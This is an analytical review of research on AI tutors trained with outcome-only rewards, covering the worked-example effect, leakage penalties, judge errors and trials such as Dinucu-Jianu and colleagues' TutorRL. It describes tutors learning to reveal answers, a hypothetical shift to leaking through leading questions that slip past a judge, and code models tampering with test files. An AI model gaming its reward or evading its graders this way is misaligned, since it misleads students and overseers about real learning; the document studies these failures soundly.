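Under the InvNormGain policies, the tutor always told students the steps that used the definition of work, and they made no reliable progress on that skill. Under the NormGain policies, the tutor always told students the steps about changes in total mechanical energy, yet they improved on that skill and scored no worse than students who had to supply about half of those steps themselves. The study had 57 students, and the policies also decided when to ask for a justification, so no single result proves much. Together, though, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that asking students for a step always teaches more than telling them. Chi could not say what made the NormGain policies better.

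### Why telling can be the better choice

There is an old and well-supported argument for showing beginners the whole solution. In 1985 the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that algebra students who studied worked examples learned faster than students who spent the time solving problems, and then made fewer errors on similar problems. This result is called the *worked-example effect*. Sweller's explanation is that a novice solving an unfamiliar problem must search for a way to the answer, which uses up the working memory needed to notice why a method works. A student who has never met successive discounts might try several operations, reach 36 by chance, and remember nothing useful. As learners gain skill, the advantage shrinks and can reverse, because the examples then cover what they already know.

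Learners tend to learn more with help than with none. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to receive ChatGPT's help, a human tutor's help or no help on algebra and statistics problems. Only ChatGPT's help produced significantly larger learning gains than no help, though the gains from ChatGPT's help and the human tutor's did not differ significantly.

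Guidance without answers also has drawbacks, which depend on the guide. News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) reports a University of Cambridge experiment in which 149 students worked on maths problems above A-level standard. Some had a human tutor and others had an AI tutor, Khanmigo Lite. Neither was meant to give answers. Afterwards, 19.2 percent of the students with the AI tutor felt stressed, compared with 5.8 percent of those with a person, and the AI group also reported working harder. Megan Ennion, who led the study, thinks a chatbot is worse than a person at detecting confusion and frustration. That extra effort may or may not lead to learning. A tutor that can't detect when a student is stuck will sometimes keep asking questions when it should explain.

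### Attempts before explanations

Manu Kapur's theory of *productive failure* seems to contradict the worked-example effect. In productive failure, students try to solve a problem before anyone has taught them how, usually fail, and then receive the lesson. In two randomised studies he published in 2014, these students learned mathematical procedures about as well as students who had the lesson first, and did better on conceptual understanding and on new kinds of problem.

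Bush, DeCaro and DeCaro, in *Playing a Social Dilemma Game as an Exploratory Learning Activity Before Instruction*, found a similar benefit outside mathematics. They taught 186 people about the tragedy of the commons, in which individuals ruin a shared resource by each taking too much. People randomly assigned to play a game about it before the lesson understood the concept better than those who were not.

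Productive failure is a theory about when to give students the explanation. The students in Kapur's studies did hear the full explanation after trying the problem, and the attempt presumably helped because it showed them what the explanation had to account for. Someone who has insisted on $35 has a reason to listen when the tutor explains why the second discount takes off only $4. The theory conflicts with the worked-example effect mainly over whether the attempt or the explanation should come first, and studies of the two also tend to measure different outcomes. Worked examples do well on speed and accuracy with similar problems, and productive failure on understanding and transfer.

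Another theory, the ICAP framework, classifies engagement by what the learner does with the information. Michelene Chi (not the Chi who worked on Cordillera) and Ruth Wylie set it out in 2014, and its name stands for interactive, constructive, active and passive. Listening to a solution is passive. Copying or underlining it is active, but only in that the learner handles the material. Explaining why it works is constructive, because the learner produces something the material didn't contain. Engagement is interactive when two people build on each other's contributions. ICAP predicts that learning improves from passive to active to constructive to interactive engagement.

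By this standard, answering a funnelling question is hardly more constructive than copying. A student who disputes the tutor's $36 and works out where the extra dollar came from is engaged constructively, even though the tutor gave an answer. ICAP may also help explain why Cordillera's overall share of questions mattered so little, since asking for an equation and asking for a reason both count as eliciting.

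### Learners who only want the answer

An adult may not want to get better at fractions. The people in Liu, Christian and colleagues' experiments were earning a few dollars for a short task, their pay didn't depend on correct answers, and the instructions encouraged them to use the AI however they liked, so typing "answer?" was sensible. Their lower scores afterwards show that they had practised less, but someone who knowingly gives up practice to save time has not obviously been harmed.

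This objection is strong where learners know what they are giving up, but the Turkish pupils mostly didn't. Those who had used GPT Base did worse on the exam but did not believe they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better. Both the practice problems and the exam counted towards their grades, so asking for the answer was a reasonable way to earn practice marks, even though it prepared them badly for the exam an hour later. A pupil's request is good evidence of what the pupil wants now, but much weaker evidence that the pupil has accepted learning less as a result.

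Some learners want a tutor that doesn't give the answer immediately. In Education Next's *11th Grader Takes An AI Tutoring Deep Dive*, a pupil found that ChatGPT answered much like Google and set up a custom version that asks questions first. A tutor could offer both approaches, provided it tells learners plainly that getting the answer immediately skips the practice.

### When telling does harm

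The clearest losses occur when an answer replaces work that the learner could have done and will later have to do alone. IBTimes UK's *Major Study Reveals 20% Exam Score Drop Among Students* describes an observational study by Strömberg, Lei and Wu of 26,811 pupils in China, where AI users' homework scores rose by 18 percent and their exam scores fell by 20 percent relative to non-users. AI users who still spent as long on their homework as non-users had comparatively small losses. The pupils chose whether to use AI, so other differences between them may be partly responsible. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares types of maths problem on a large learning platform. According to FutureEd, study behaviour changed only on problems that are easy to hand to an AI, and the change disappeared when someone was supervising.

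Being told the answer seems to harm learners less when they have already made a real attempt, when the step isn't the point of the exercise, or when they are beginners who then have to use the solution. This is partly inference, because each condition rests on a different kind of study. Pooled results don't settle the question either, since the meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in effects between types of learning task, lengths of intervention or AI models.

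The conflicting results on lasting effects are harder to explain. Contractor and Reyes' undergraduates kept their advantage for a week. But in a trial by Barcaui with 120 participants, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also covers, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the control group on a surprise test 45 days later. The longer delay or the way people used the chatbots may explain the difference. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites another experiment, by Karny and colleagues, in which AI help improved performance at the time but led to no detectable loss or gain afterwards. The paper warns that the trials so far do not establish durable loss of skill.

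The most useful missing experiment would be to give two groups the same chatbot with the same correct solutions, let it state the answer to only one group, and test both groups weeks later. Cordillera came close to this for single steps, with 57 students, but none of the chatbot trials has done it for whole answers.

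## The argument that rewarding only success favours telling

An outcome-only reward is the same whether or not telling harms a particular learner. The argument that training on such a reward makes a tutor tell more often has five premises:

1. The program measures success on the task that the dialogue was about, while the student can still read the dialogue.
2. The agent can state the correct answer.
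3. Stating the answer raises measured success more reliably than guiding the student does.
4. Telling occurs in enough of the training dialogues for the updates to reinforce it.
5. Nothing in the reward counts against telling.

If all five hold, a student who takes the test with the stated answer in view only has to copy it. Telling therefore usually leads to a higher solve rate than guiding on the same problem, and no deduction from the reward offsets this advantage. As long as some of the sampled dialogues contain telling, those dialogues tend to score above their group's average, so group-relative training makes telling more common and guiding rarer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues expected this to happen with their own reward when the penalty for leaking was set to zero, and their results confirmed it.

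A designer can block the conclusion by making any one of the premises false.

| Premise | Ways to make it false |
| --- | --- |
| Same task, dialogue still visible | Test the student on a new problem, hide the tutor's words during the test, or test much later |
| The agent can state the answer | Use a tutor that doesn't know the answer, which is rarely practical |
| Telling works better than guiding | Make the guiding good enough to catch up |
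| Telling occurs in training | Start from a tutor that already guides, or offer it only moves that withhold the answer |
| Nothing counts against telling | Subtract a leakage penalty, add a reward gate, or reward good teaching turn by turn |

### Eight dialogues on one problem

Suppose a tutor holds eight dialogues about the jacket, and the program samples 20 attempts from the student after each. The tutor tells the student the answer in two dialogues and guides the student in the other six.

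| Dialogue | Solve rate | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling (two dialogues) | 0.95 | +1.66 |
| Guiding | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Guiding | 0.55 | −0.31 |
| Guiding (two dialogues) | 0.50 | −0.55 |
| Guiding | 0.45 | −0.80 |
| Guiding | 0.40 | −1.05 |

The average solve rate is 0.6125 and the standard deviation is about 0.203. Only the two telling dialogues are above the average, so training reinforces them and discourages all six guiding dialogues, including the best. Without the telling dialogues, the average would have been 0.50 and the best guiding dialogue would have had an advantage of +1.55, so training would have taught the tutor to guide better.

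The same calculation works for any mixture. Let *p* be the share of dialogues in which the tutor tells, *T* the average reward after telling and *G* the average reward after guiding. Before the division by the standard deviation, the average advantages are:

telling: (1 − p)(T − G)

guiding: −p(T − G)

In the example, *T* − *G* is 0.45 and *p* is 0.25, which gives +0.3375 for each telling dialogue and −0.1125 for each guiding one. The direction of the push depends only on whether *T* is greater than *G*. The push on each telling dialogue is stronger when telling is rare, because the average it is compared with then comes mostly from guiding dialogues.

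So telling doesn't have to be common at the start of training. The 2025 training run contained about 2,000 groups of eight dialogues. If a tutor told the student the answer in only 2 percent of its dialogues, about 15 percent of those groups, or some 300, would still contain at least one such dialogue. The model that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues started from told the answer in 29 percent of its dialogues.

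Newer models also supply much of the answer without any training as tutors. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, showed four language models a simulated student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and let them interrupt once. On 30 brain teasers, 14 percent of the models' messages revealed the full solution and another 45 percent came close. When people did the same task, the figures were 5 and 30 percent.

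Fine-tuning a tutor on examples of good guidance before reinforcement learning can make telling rarer. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with dialogues in which a larger model played the tutor. The judge's score for avoiding leakage rose from 64 to 77 out of 100, but its score for accuracy fell from 88 to 80. If the reward still favours telling, this fine-tuning probably only delays the problem, because the few remaining cases of telling receive large advantages.

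### The pressure from turn costs

Long conversations use more computation and more of the student's time, so a designer may well want to discourage them. The simplest way is to reduce the reward slightly with every turn. Guiding normally takes more turns than telling, so this penalty lowers the reward for guiding more.

A penalty for each turn matters most when telling and guiding work equally well, because even a tiny one then determines which the tutor learns. Suppose again that all eight dialogues about the jacket end with a solve rate of 1, four by telling and four by guiding, but that telling takes one tutor turn, guiding takes four, and each turn reduces the reward by 0.01. The rewards are then 0.99 for telling and 0.96 for guiding. Their average is 0.975 and their standard deviation is 0.015, so telling gets an advantage of +1 and guiding gets −1. A penalty of 0.001 per turn would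 give exactly the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences.

A larger penalty per turn can make telling earn more reward than guiding even when it solves fewer problems. Suppose guiding reaches a solve rate of 1 in seven turns and telling reaches 0.95 in two. With a penalty of 0.02 per turn, guiding earns 0.86 and telling earns 0.91. A *discount*, which multiplies the reward by a number slightly below 1 for every turn, has a similar effect. With a discount of 0.98, guiding earns about 0.87 and telling about 0.91.

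Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues applied no discount, so discounting cannot explain any telling in their experiments. Chang and colleagues penalised long dialogues but limited the size of the penalty. Their judge scored eight qualities of the teaching, and they rounded each score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The penalty could lower a score only as far as the bottom of its rounding band, so a long dialogue rated 0.9 could fall towards 0.8 but never below it, and would still beat a short one rated 0.7.

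Adding this penalty cut the average dialogue from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. Scores fell from 93.3 to 88.6 for Socratic guidance and from 93.9 to 90.7 for adapting to the student, as one would expect if good guidance takes time. But the score for avoiding leakage rose from 84.7 to 89.3. The tutor guided slightly less well but did not tell more, probably because leakage was one of the eight qualities in the reward. The same judge was used in training and to produce these scores, so they may be too high.

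Macina and colleagues penalize long turns rather than long conversations. Each tutor turn has a limit of 150 visible tokens, and exceeding it reduces any positive reward. A tutor that wrote 300 tokens in every turn would lose half of that reward, while one that asked ten short questions would lose nothing. The penalty therefore discourages lecturing, which is when a tutor is most likely to give away a whole solution.

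### Paying, neutral and costly telling

A reward scheme *favours* telling when telling earns a higher average reward than guiding, is *neutral* when the two earn the same, and *disfavours* telling when it earns less. These cases are easy to confuse because a designer can add a penalty for telling and still leave its average reward higher than that of guiding.

In the example, telling earns a reward of 0.95 and guiding earns 0.50. If a judge catches every case of telling, a leakage penalty of 0.3 lowers the reward for telling to 0.65, which is still well above the reward for guiding. The penalty has to exceed 0.45 before guiding earns more, or 0.60 if the judge misses one case in four. Tutors that guide badly need a larger penalty still, because the gap between the two rewards is wider.

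Training changes behaviour only through differences in reward, so removing the advantage of telling is not enough to reduce it. When telling and guiding earn the same on average, telling scores higher in some groups and lower in others by luck, and over many groups these differences roughly cancel. A tutor that told in 60 percent of its dialogues at the start then has no systematic pressure to tell less. Chat models usually have such a habit before this training, and Macina and colleagues found that it survived training under a test on which telling no longer helped. Any penalty per turn also gives telling the advantage again.

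A neutral result doesn't show that telling and guiding teach equally well, either. The problem may have been so easy that the student would have solved it anyway, or the test may have been too crude to detect a difference.

Even a penalty for telling may not be enough if the tutor already tells in nearly every dialogue. If it tells in 98 percent of dialogues, about 85 percent of groups of eight will contain only telling, so the update has no guiding to reinforce in those groups.

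### Does the tutor know the answer?

A tutor that states a wrong answer may do worse than one that asks a decent question. If a wrong answer from the tutor in the example leaves the student with a solve rate of zero, telling would have to be right about 53 percent of the time to match the guiding dialogues' average of 0.50. The untrained tutor in the 2025 experiments solved 66 percent of the problems, so telling would still have scored higher than guiding, though by a much smaller margin than in the table.

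That average is slightly misleading because training compares dialogues on the same problem. On problems the tutor nearly always gets right, telling gains close to the full 0.45. On problems it nearly always gets wrong, telling does worse than guiding. A tutor that can judge which problems it will get right could therefore learn to give the answer when it is confident and ask questions when it isn't. The overall rate of telling would not show this pattern.

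Withholding the answer from the tutor doesn't help much if the tutor can work it out. Macina and colleagues gave their tutors only the problem and the conversation, and the untrained Qwen3-14B still gave away the solution in 98 percent of dialogues. In school mathematics, withholding the answer helps less with each generation of models. It helps even less with an interviewer whose reward requires only that the interviewee state some reason, because the interviewer then only needs to suggest a plausible reason, not a correct one.

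### Will the student use it?

Students can ignore or distrust a tutor's advice, and they differ a great deal in how readily they take it. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated chess players a position, a bad move and a tutor's guidance, and counted how often the players switched to the recommended move. Players they had trained on real people's games and on examples of guidance switched 91 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4, instructed to play the student, switched 72 percent of the time. Maia2, which predicts human moves but can't read text, chose the recommended move 27 percent of the time.

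A tutor trained against a simulated student like Maia2 would learn neither to tell nor to guide, because nothing it wrote would affect the reward. The argument depends on the difference in reward between telling and guiding. A student who ignores answers usually ignores hints too, which lowers both rewards and can leave the difference about the same.

Real students vary more than simulated ones. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) describes students who request hint after hint without engaging with the material, and others who avoid hints even when they need them. Hints that give the exact next step raise completion rates but often fail to teach a strategy that transfers. With the first kind of student, telling would probably earn the agent even more reward than it does with a simulated one.

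The argument can also be weaker when almost any reply leads the student to the answer, because guiding then does nearly as well as telling. Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026) note in *AdaTutor* that a language model told to act out a misconception may drop it after feedback that doesn't address it. They therefore built a simulated student with an explicit record of what it knows and believes, and one step of the simulation decides whether the feedback should change that record.

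Their results are some of the best evidence that more explicit help raises success on the same problem, at least in arithmetic. They compared tutors that always used one strategy, and none of the strategies allowed the tutor to state the final answer. After five turns, students had solved the following shares of grade-school word problems and of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science:

| Strategy | Word problems | Science questions |
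| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask students to explain their reasoning | 7% | 41% |
| Minimal hint | 8% | 42% |
| Contrast the error with correct reasoning | 23% | 54% |
| Break the next step into smaller ones | 33% | 52% |
| State and explain the rule | 49% | 50% |
| Work through a similar problem | 66% | 49% |

On the word problems, supplying more of the reasoning generally led to more success. In science it made much less difference, so the premise that telling works better has to be checked for each subject and each kind of student.

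Ambati and colleagues then trained a tutor on whichever strategy led to the most correct answers on the same problem. In its first turn on word problems, the tutor chose to work through a similar problem 80 percent of the time. Telling was not among the options, but selecting for success still pushed the tutor towards the strategy that had worked best, which was also one of the most explicit.

The experiments by Teo and colleagues suggest more directly that students can succeed without doing the reasoning. In one condition, the simulated student had to answer immediately after the interruption, without further thinking. On debugging tasks, this raised the net gain in correct answers from 17 to 24 percentage points, possibly because the messages already contained the fix. In mathematics, the student did better with time to continue, so the help less often replaced its thinking completely.

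### Does the test have to be immediate?

The argument fails if success means something other than solving the same problem with the dialogue in view. Cordillera, the physics tutor, was trained on students' gains on a separate test, and its best policies asked students for some steps and told them others. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that the proper measure of learning is a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned. Outcome-only rewards therefore favour telling when the tutor can bring about the outcome directly by supplying the answer, but not in general.

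The measured gain depends heavily on the choice of test. In Teo and colleagues' experiments, the models' interruptions produced a net gain of 20 percentage points on the original problem, but no significant gain on a new problem that needed the same skill, even though the student still had the whole assisted attempt in its input.

Studies can measure a more distant outcome with real pupils. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a randomised trial in UK classrooms, measured whether pupils correctly answered the first question of the next unit, which covered a different topic. Pupils helped by Google's LearnLM were about 10 percentage points more likely to get it right than pupils given fixed hints. A tutor could hardly raise that score by stating the answer to the earlier question.

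Such a reward is hard to produce thousands of times a day. Waiting doesn't work with a simulated student because its weights never change, so a designer has to imitate the delay by changing the problem or removing part of the conversation from the student's input.

### Is it the agent's fault?

A tutor that tells the student the answer does exactly what it is rewarded for, so it can seem unfair to accuse it of gaming the reward. Krakovna and colleagues would largely agree, since they place the fault in the task specification. They also point out that finding a loophole is a success for someone testing whether an algorithm can maximise a given score, but a failure for someone who wanted the outcome the score was supposed to represent. They add that there is no objective way to separate these loopholes from welcome new solutions.

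The 2025 tutors had conflicting specifications. Their written instructions prohibited revealing the answer, but the reward without a penalty encouraged it. Training enforced only the reward, so "only doing what it was asked" is not quite right for these tutors. The designers still created the conflict, in this case deliberately, to see what would happen without the penalty.

The word "gaming" also suggests intention, as when a pupil copies homework knowing that the teacher wanted something else. An agent can exploit a reward without understanding the task or deciding to cheat. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over.

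Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, count a policy as reward hacking if it earns at least a chosen fraction of the maximum reward and violates separately stated teaching constraints by more than a chosen amount. The definition does not refer to intention. One constraint sets a minimum of 0.4 for how much thinking the tutor demands over ten consecutive actions. A simple explanation counts as 0.2 and an exercise as 0.8, so a tutor that gave only simple explanations would fail.

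This makes the label measurable, but also dependent on what the designer wrote down. Without a constraint against telling, a tutor that tells in every dialogue hasn't violated anything. That conclusion is right if the designer only wanted correct homework.

A tutor's telling can therefore be called "specification gaming" even if the model didn't know the purpose of the tutoring or represent the reward. In the eight-dialogue example, training produces more telling simply by raising the probability of the words in the two best-scoring dialogues. A capable model might also tell because it has worked out how its dialogues will be scored. Both kinds of tutor would earn the same rewards, so any claim that a tutor meant to exploit its reward needs separate evidence, such as the reasoning it writes before it replies.

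## Tutors trained on student success, and what a leakage penalty changes

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the argument directly by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a tutor several times, varying how much reward it lost for giving away the answer. Each run used the same simulated student and eight dialogues per problem, and the researchers kept 500 other problems for testing.

### The reward

The reward for a finished dialogue is:

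r = solve rate + (acceptance − 1) × λ

Acceptance is 1 if all the judges accept the dialogue and 0 if any judge rejects it. The tutor's reward is therefore the solve rate for an accepted dialogue, and the solve rate minus λ, the *leakage penalty*, for a rejected one. If six of the student's eight answers about the jacket are right and λ is 0.5, the reward is 0.75 if the dialogue is accepted and 0.25 if it is rejected. When λ is zero, the judges' decisions don't affect the reward.

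During training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judged the tutors using two prompts. One contained the rules on giving the answer away. The other covered style, with instructions to reject tutors that wrote long messages, did most of the talking, switched languages or broke off mid-sentence. The judge gave two verdicts on each prompt, and a single rejection triggered the penalty. The name "leakage penalty" is therefore slightly misleading, because a tutor could be penalized for writing long messages even if it gave nothing away.

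Requiring four acceptances catches more telling but also rejects more good guiding. Suppose each of the two leakage verdicts catches 60 percent of telling, and each of the four verdicts wrongly rejects 5 percent of guiding. If the errors were independent, the judges would catch at least 84 percent of telling and wrongly reject about 19 percent of guiding. But one model reading the same dialogue twice will often make the same mistake twice, so the extra verdicts probably raise both rates by less than this.

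In a variant that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues call *hard*, a rejected dialogue earns −λ whatever the solve rate. This reward gate matters most when the judges reject all eight dialogues in a group. The ordinary reward subtracts λ from all eight, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. Training therefore still reinforces the dialogues with the highest solve rates, which may be the ones that gave away the most. Under the hard reward, all eight earn the same amount, so training reinforces none of them.

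The program also adjusted the reward slightly for format, such as by adding 0.1 when the tutor ended the conversation before the turn limit. That could favour giving the answer if guided conversations ran to the limit more often, but only by 0.1.

### Training without a penalty

Before training, the tutor leaked the answer in 29.3 percent of the test dialogues, and the student's solve rate rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points. After training with λ = 0, the tutor leaked the answer in 89.5 percent, and the solve rate rose by an average of 36.2 points. Gemma3-27B, which is from a different model family than the training judge, judged leakage in the tests so that no tutor could benefit from having adapted to the training judge's quirks.

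The gain is about as large as copying would produce. The student solved roughly 25 percent of the problems unaided, so the gain brought it to about 61 percent after these dialogues. The tutor's starting model solved 66 percent, and a student who only copies can't do better than the tutor. The comparison is rough, because 25 and 66 percent are averages over the whole collection of problems. But training did not make the tutor better at mathematics, since its problem-solving accuracy on MathTutorBench, an independent benchmark for tutoring models, was 0.87 before training and 0.86 afterwards.

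One conversation with the λ = 0 tutor is an extreme case. The problem asks for the sum of all values of x that satisfy this equation:

(x² − 5x + 5)^(x² + 4x − 60) = 1

Before the student has written anything, the tutor greets them and suggests breaking the problem down together. In the same message, it lists three ways a power can equal 1, solves each case, and adds up the solutions to get 3, which is the correct answer.

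The damage from training with λ = 0 was much easier to see in whole conversations than in single replies. MathTutorBench uses a learned scorer of teaching quality to compare a model's single replies with those of human teachers. On its scaffolding task, the untrained tutor beat the teacher 37 percent of the time and the λ = 0 tutor 39 percent. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues applied the scorer to the tutors' own test dialogues, the average score fell from −0.2 for the untrained tutor to −2.8 for the λ = 0 tutor.

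### Raising the penalty

The results for the other values of λ, and for some comparison models, were as follows:

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Dialogues with leakage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
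| Hard, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% |
| Hard, with no reward for the solve rate | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Compared with no penalty, a penalty of λ = 0.5 removed most of the leakage, reducing it by 64 points, while the student's gain fell by only 5. This tutor leaked slightly less often than the untrained model, yet the student's gain was nearly three times as large. Training on student success can therefore produce more effective help that the judges accept, provided that the penalty for telling is large enough. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced leakage by another 20 points, but the gain fell by another 10.

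Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe a trade-off between student success and teaching quality. Part of the trade-off arises because the test counts a copied answer as a success. A tutor that stops giving answers loses those successes even if the student understands as much as before. The results don't show how much of the lost success came from copying and how much came from useful help.

Leakage also doesn't fall steadily as the penalty rises. It was 10.6 percent at λ = 0.75, 18.4 percent at 1.0 and 5.4 percent at 1.5, and the λ = 1.0 tutor did worse than the λ = 0.75 tutor on both measures. With one test dialogue on each of the 500 problems, chance would shift each leakage figure by about 3 points either way, which is too little to explain a rise of nearly 8. The training runs probably differed. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues give one result for each setting and acknowledge that simulated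 conversations add variance and can make training unstable. I would not read much into differences between neighbouring values of λ, but the drop from 89.5 percent to 25.1 percent is much larger than any of these irregularities.

A penalty had a more regular effect in *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies models that tamper with the files used to check a program instead of solving the task. With the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, larger penalties consistently reduced cheating, from 38 to 15 percent on one set of programming problems and from 14 to 3 percent on another. The tutoring results may be less even partly because leakage is harder to detect. The tutor's penalty depends on a language model's reading of a conversation, whereas a simple comparison of files reveals tampering during training.

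Training the tutor on good examples did not substitute for the penalty. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on about 14,000 conversations that the judges had accepted. The tutor then leaked in 36.0 percent of dialogues, more than before, and the gain was only 8.9 points. They argue that a tutor trained on a fixed set of dialogues cannot learn from the conversations it later produces.

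### How large the penalty has to be

In the jacket example, where telling earns 0.95 and guiding 0.50 on average, a perfect judge needs λ above 0.45. The advantages of the eight dialogues change with λ as follows:

| Dialogue | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling (solve rate 0.95) | +1.66 | +1.31 | −1.59 | −1.72 |
| Best guiding (0.60) | −0.06 | +0.73 | +1.24 | +0.79 |
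| Worst guiding (0.40) | −1.05 | −1.60 | −0.18 | +0.35 |

At λ = 0.3, training still favours telling. At 0.75, it discourages telling and clearly favours the best guiding dialogue over the worst. At 1.5, the two telling dialogues lower the average so much that even the worst guiding dialogue is reinforced, so the tutor learns mainly to avoid rejection and less about how to guide well. This may partly explain why the student's gain was lower with the heaviest penalties, although the effect disappears in groups where the judges accept everything.

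Real judges make mistakes in both directions. Let *c* be the share of telling dialogues that the judge rejects and *w* the share of guiding dialogues that it wrongly rejects. The average rewards are then:

telling: 0.95 − cλ

guiding: 0.50 − wλ

As long as *c* is larger than *w*, guiding earns more when:

λ > 0.45 / (c − w)

If the judge misses 20 percent of telling and wrongly rejects 10 percent of guiding, then *c* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.1, so λ must exceed 0.45 / 0.7, or about 0.64. The real tutor's leakage fell sharply at λ = 0.5, which suggests that telling had a smaller advantage over guiding on many of the real problems. This is plausible because the tutor often got the answer wrong.

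Statisticians call the difference *c* − *w* Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out its role in group-relative training with a pass/fail grader. If the index is positive, training moves towards correct behaviour, and the grader's errors mainly slow it down. At zero, training favours neither correct nor incorrect behaviour, and below zero it makes behaviour worse. The paper's experiments on Python programming with artificial grading errors showed the same reversal at zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a research synthesis on imperfect graders, also gives *c* − *w* as the scaling factor.

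A tutor's judge has to meet a stricter requirement than the graders in that analysis, because its penalty must outweigh the higher reward that telling already gets. A judge that rejects 30 percent of telling and 10 percent of guiding has a positive index, but in the jacket example λ would have to exceed 2.25 for guiding to score higher than telling.

Once λ is above 1, raising it further can't change which dialogues rank highest. Solve rates lie between 0 and 1, so every accepted dialogue gets a higher reward than every rejected one, apart from small adjustments for format. The leakage that remained at λ = 1.25 and 1.5 therefore needs another explanation. The training judges may have accepted some dialogues in which the tutor gave away the answer, they may have rejected every dialogue in some groups, or the tutor may have needed more training.

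A grader's overall error rate can also hide a pattern of errors that the tutor learns to exploit. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which different patterns of grading error led to slow learning, a plateau or a collapse. Neither the overall error rate nor Youden's index reliably predicted which would happen.

Suppose the judge rejects every dialogue in which the tutor states the answer openly, but only 20 percent of those in which the tutor gives it away through leading questions. If open statements make up three-quarters of all telling, the judge catches 80 percent of telling overall. With λ = 0.75, and if the judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of guiding dialogues, open telling earns 0.20, guiding about 0.43 and leading questions 0.80. Training would then replace open telling with leading questions, and the overall catch rate would fall from 80 percent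 towards 20 percent.

### Answer fragments and hints that pass

Tutors trained with a low penalty used something like this shortcut when they asked questions such as "2+3=?". A higher penalty didn't reliably prevent it. The λ = 0.75 tutor stated 81 itself in the conversation about the calculator keys. A student who repeated 81 would have been wrong, which would at least have lowered that dialogue's solve rate. The untrained DeepSeek-V3 worked through the same problem in its first message and reached the correct answer, 6,561. The student then repeated it, so neither student had done the main reasoning.

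In a milder case, a tutor trained with the hard reward is allowed to plan privately before each message. The problem gives two perpendicular vectors, (x − 1, 2) and (4, y), and asks for the minimum of 9^x + 3^y. The tutor sets up the equation in its private notes, then asks the student to find a relationship between x and y, adding that the dot product of perpendicular vectors must be zero.

The student still has to write the equation and find the minimum, which is most of the work. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues label the example as free of leakage, but Macina and colleagues' judge might well reject it for naming a key fact before the student has attempted anything. Even a severe penalty enforces only the judge's rule. Macina and colleagues later applied their stricter rule to the released tutor and found leakage in 83 percent of its dialogues. The model card for that release, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*,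 does not list a λ that would link it to one of the results above.

### Little leakage and little gain

Google's LearnLM models leaked answers less often than the λ = 0 tutor, but also raised the solve rate less. LearnLM 2.0 Flash leaked in 0.9 percent of dialogues and raised the solve rate by 4.3 points, while LearnLM 1.5 Pro leaked in 2.6 percent and raised it by 1.5 points. LearnLM 2.0 Flash scored 6.8 for teaching quality, the highest of any tutor in the comparison. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may avoid leaking so strictly that it fails to help students who need more direct guidance.

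Another possibility is that the simulated student was poor at using questions. LearnLM did much better with real pupils in the UK trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. Pupils who retried a question they had got wrong answered correctly 93.0 percent of the time after a session with LearnLM, 91.2 percent after one with a human tutor and 65.4 percent after a fixed hint.

The trial was easier for LearnLM in several ways. The questions were multiple-choice, human tutors could rewrite its messages, and its prompt explained the misconception behind the pupil's wrong answer. Still, given the trial's results, a gain of 4.3 points with one small language model is weak grounds for concluding that LearnLM can't help people. The results also give some support to the suggestion that it was too strict. Tutors most often edited its messages to adjust the pace (44.3 percent of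 edits), often because pupils were losing patience with more questions.

### A clinical tutor that revealed the diagnosis

*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in medical teaching. Its tutor leads a group of students on a simulated ward round. In each round of discussion, the students send the tutor their analyses of a case, the tutor replies to the whole group, and the students then question the patient or a medical expert. During training, all the participants are language models.

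In exploratory runs, He and colleagues rewarded the correct final diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal it early. Their tutor had a hidden list of the reasoning steps leading to each case's conclusion, so it could do this more easily than the maths tutor, which had to work out the answer itself. When the tutor reveals the diagnosis, every student in the group loses the chance to reason their way to it. Their account shows that the failure can occur outside mathematics, but they report no rate of early disclosure and no comparison run.

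Their final reward instead scores each of the tutor's responses on three axes:

- **Instructions and structure.** The response has the required format, its private notes summarise the discussion and the teaching goal, and its message to the group is an open question and not a statement or an answer.
- **Analysis.** The private notes assess each student separately and identify what the group agrees on, disputes or has missed.
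- **Clinical accuracy and safety.** The medical facts are correct and the guidance puts the patient's safety first.

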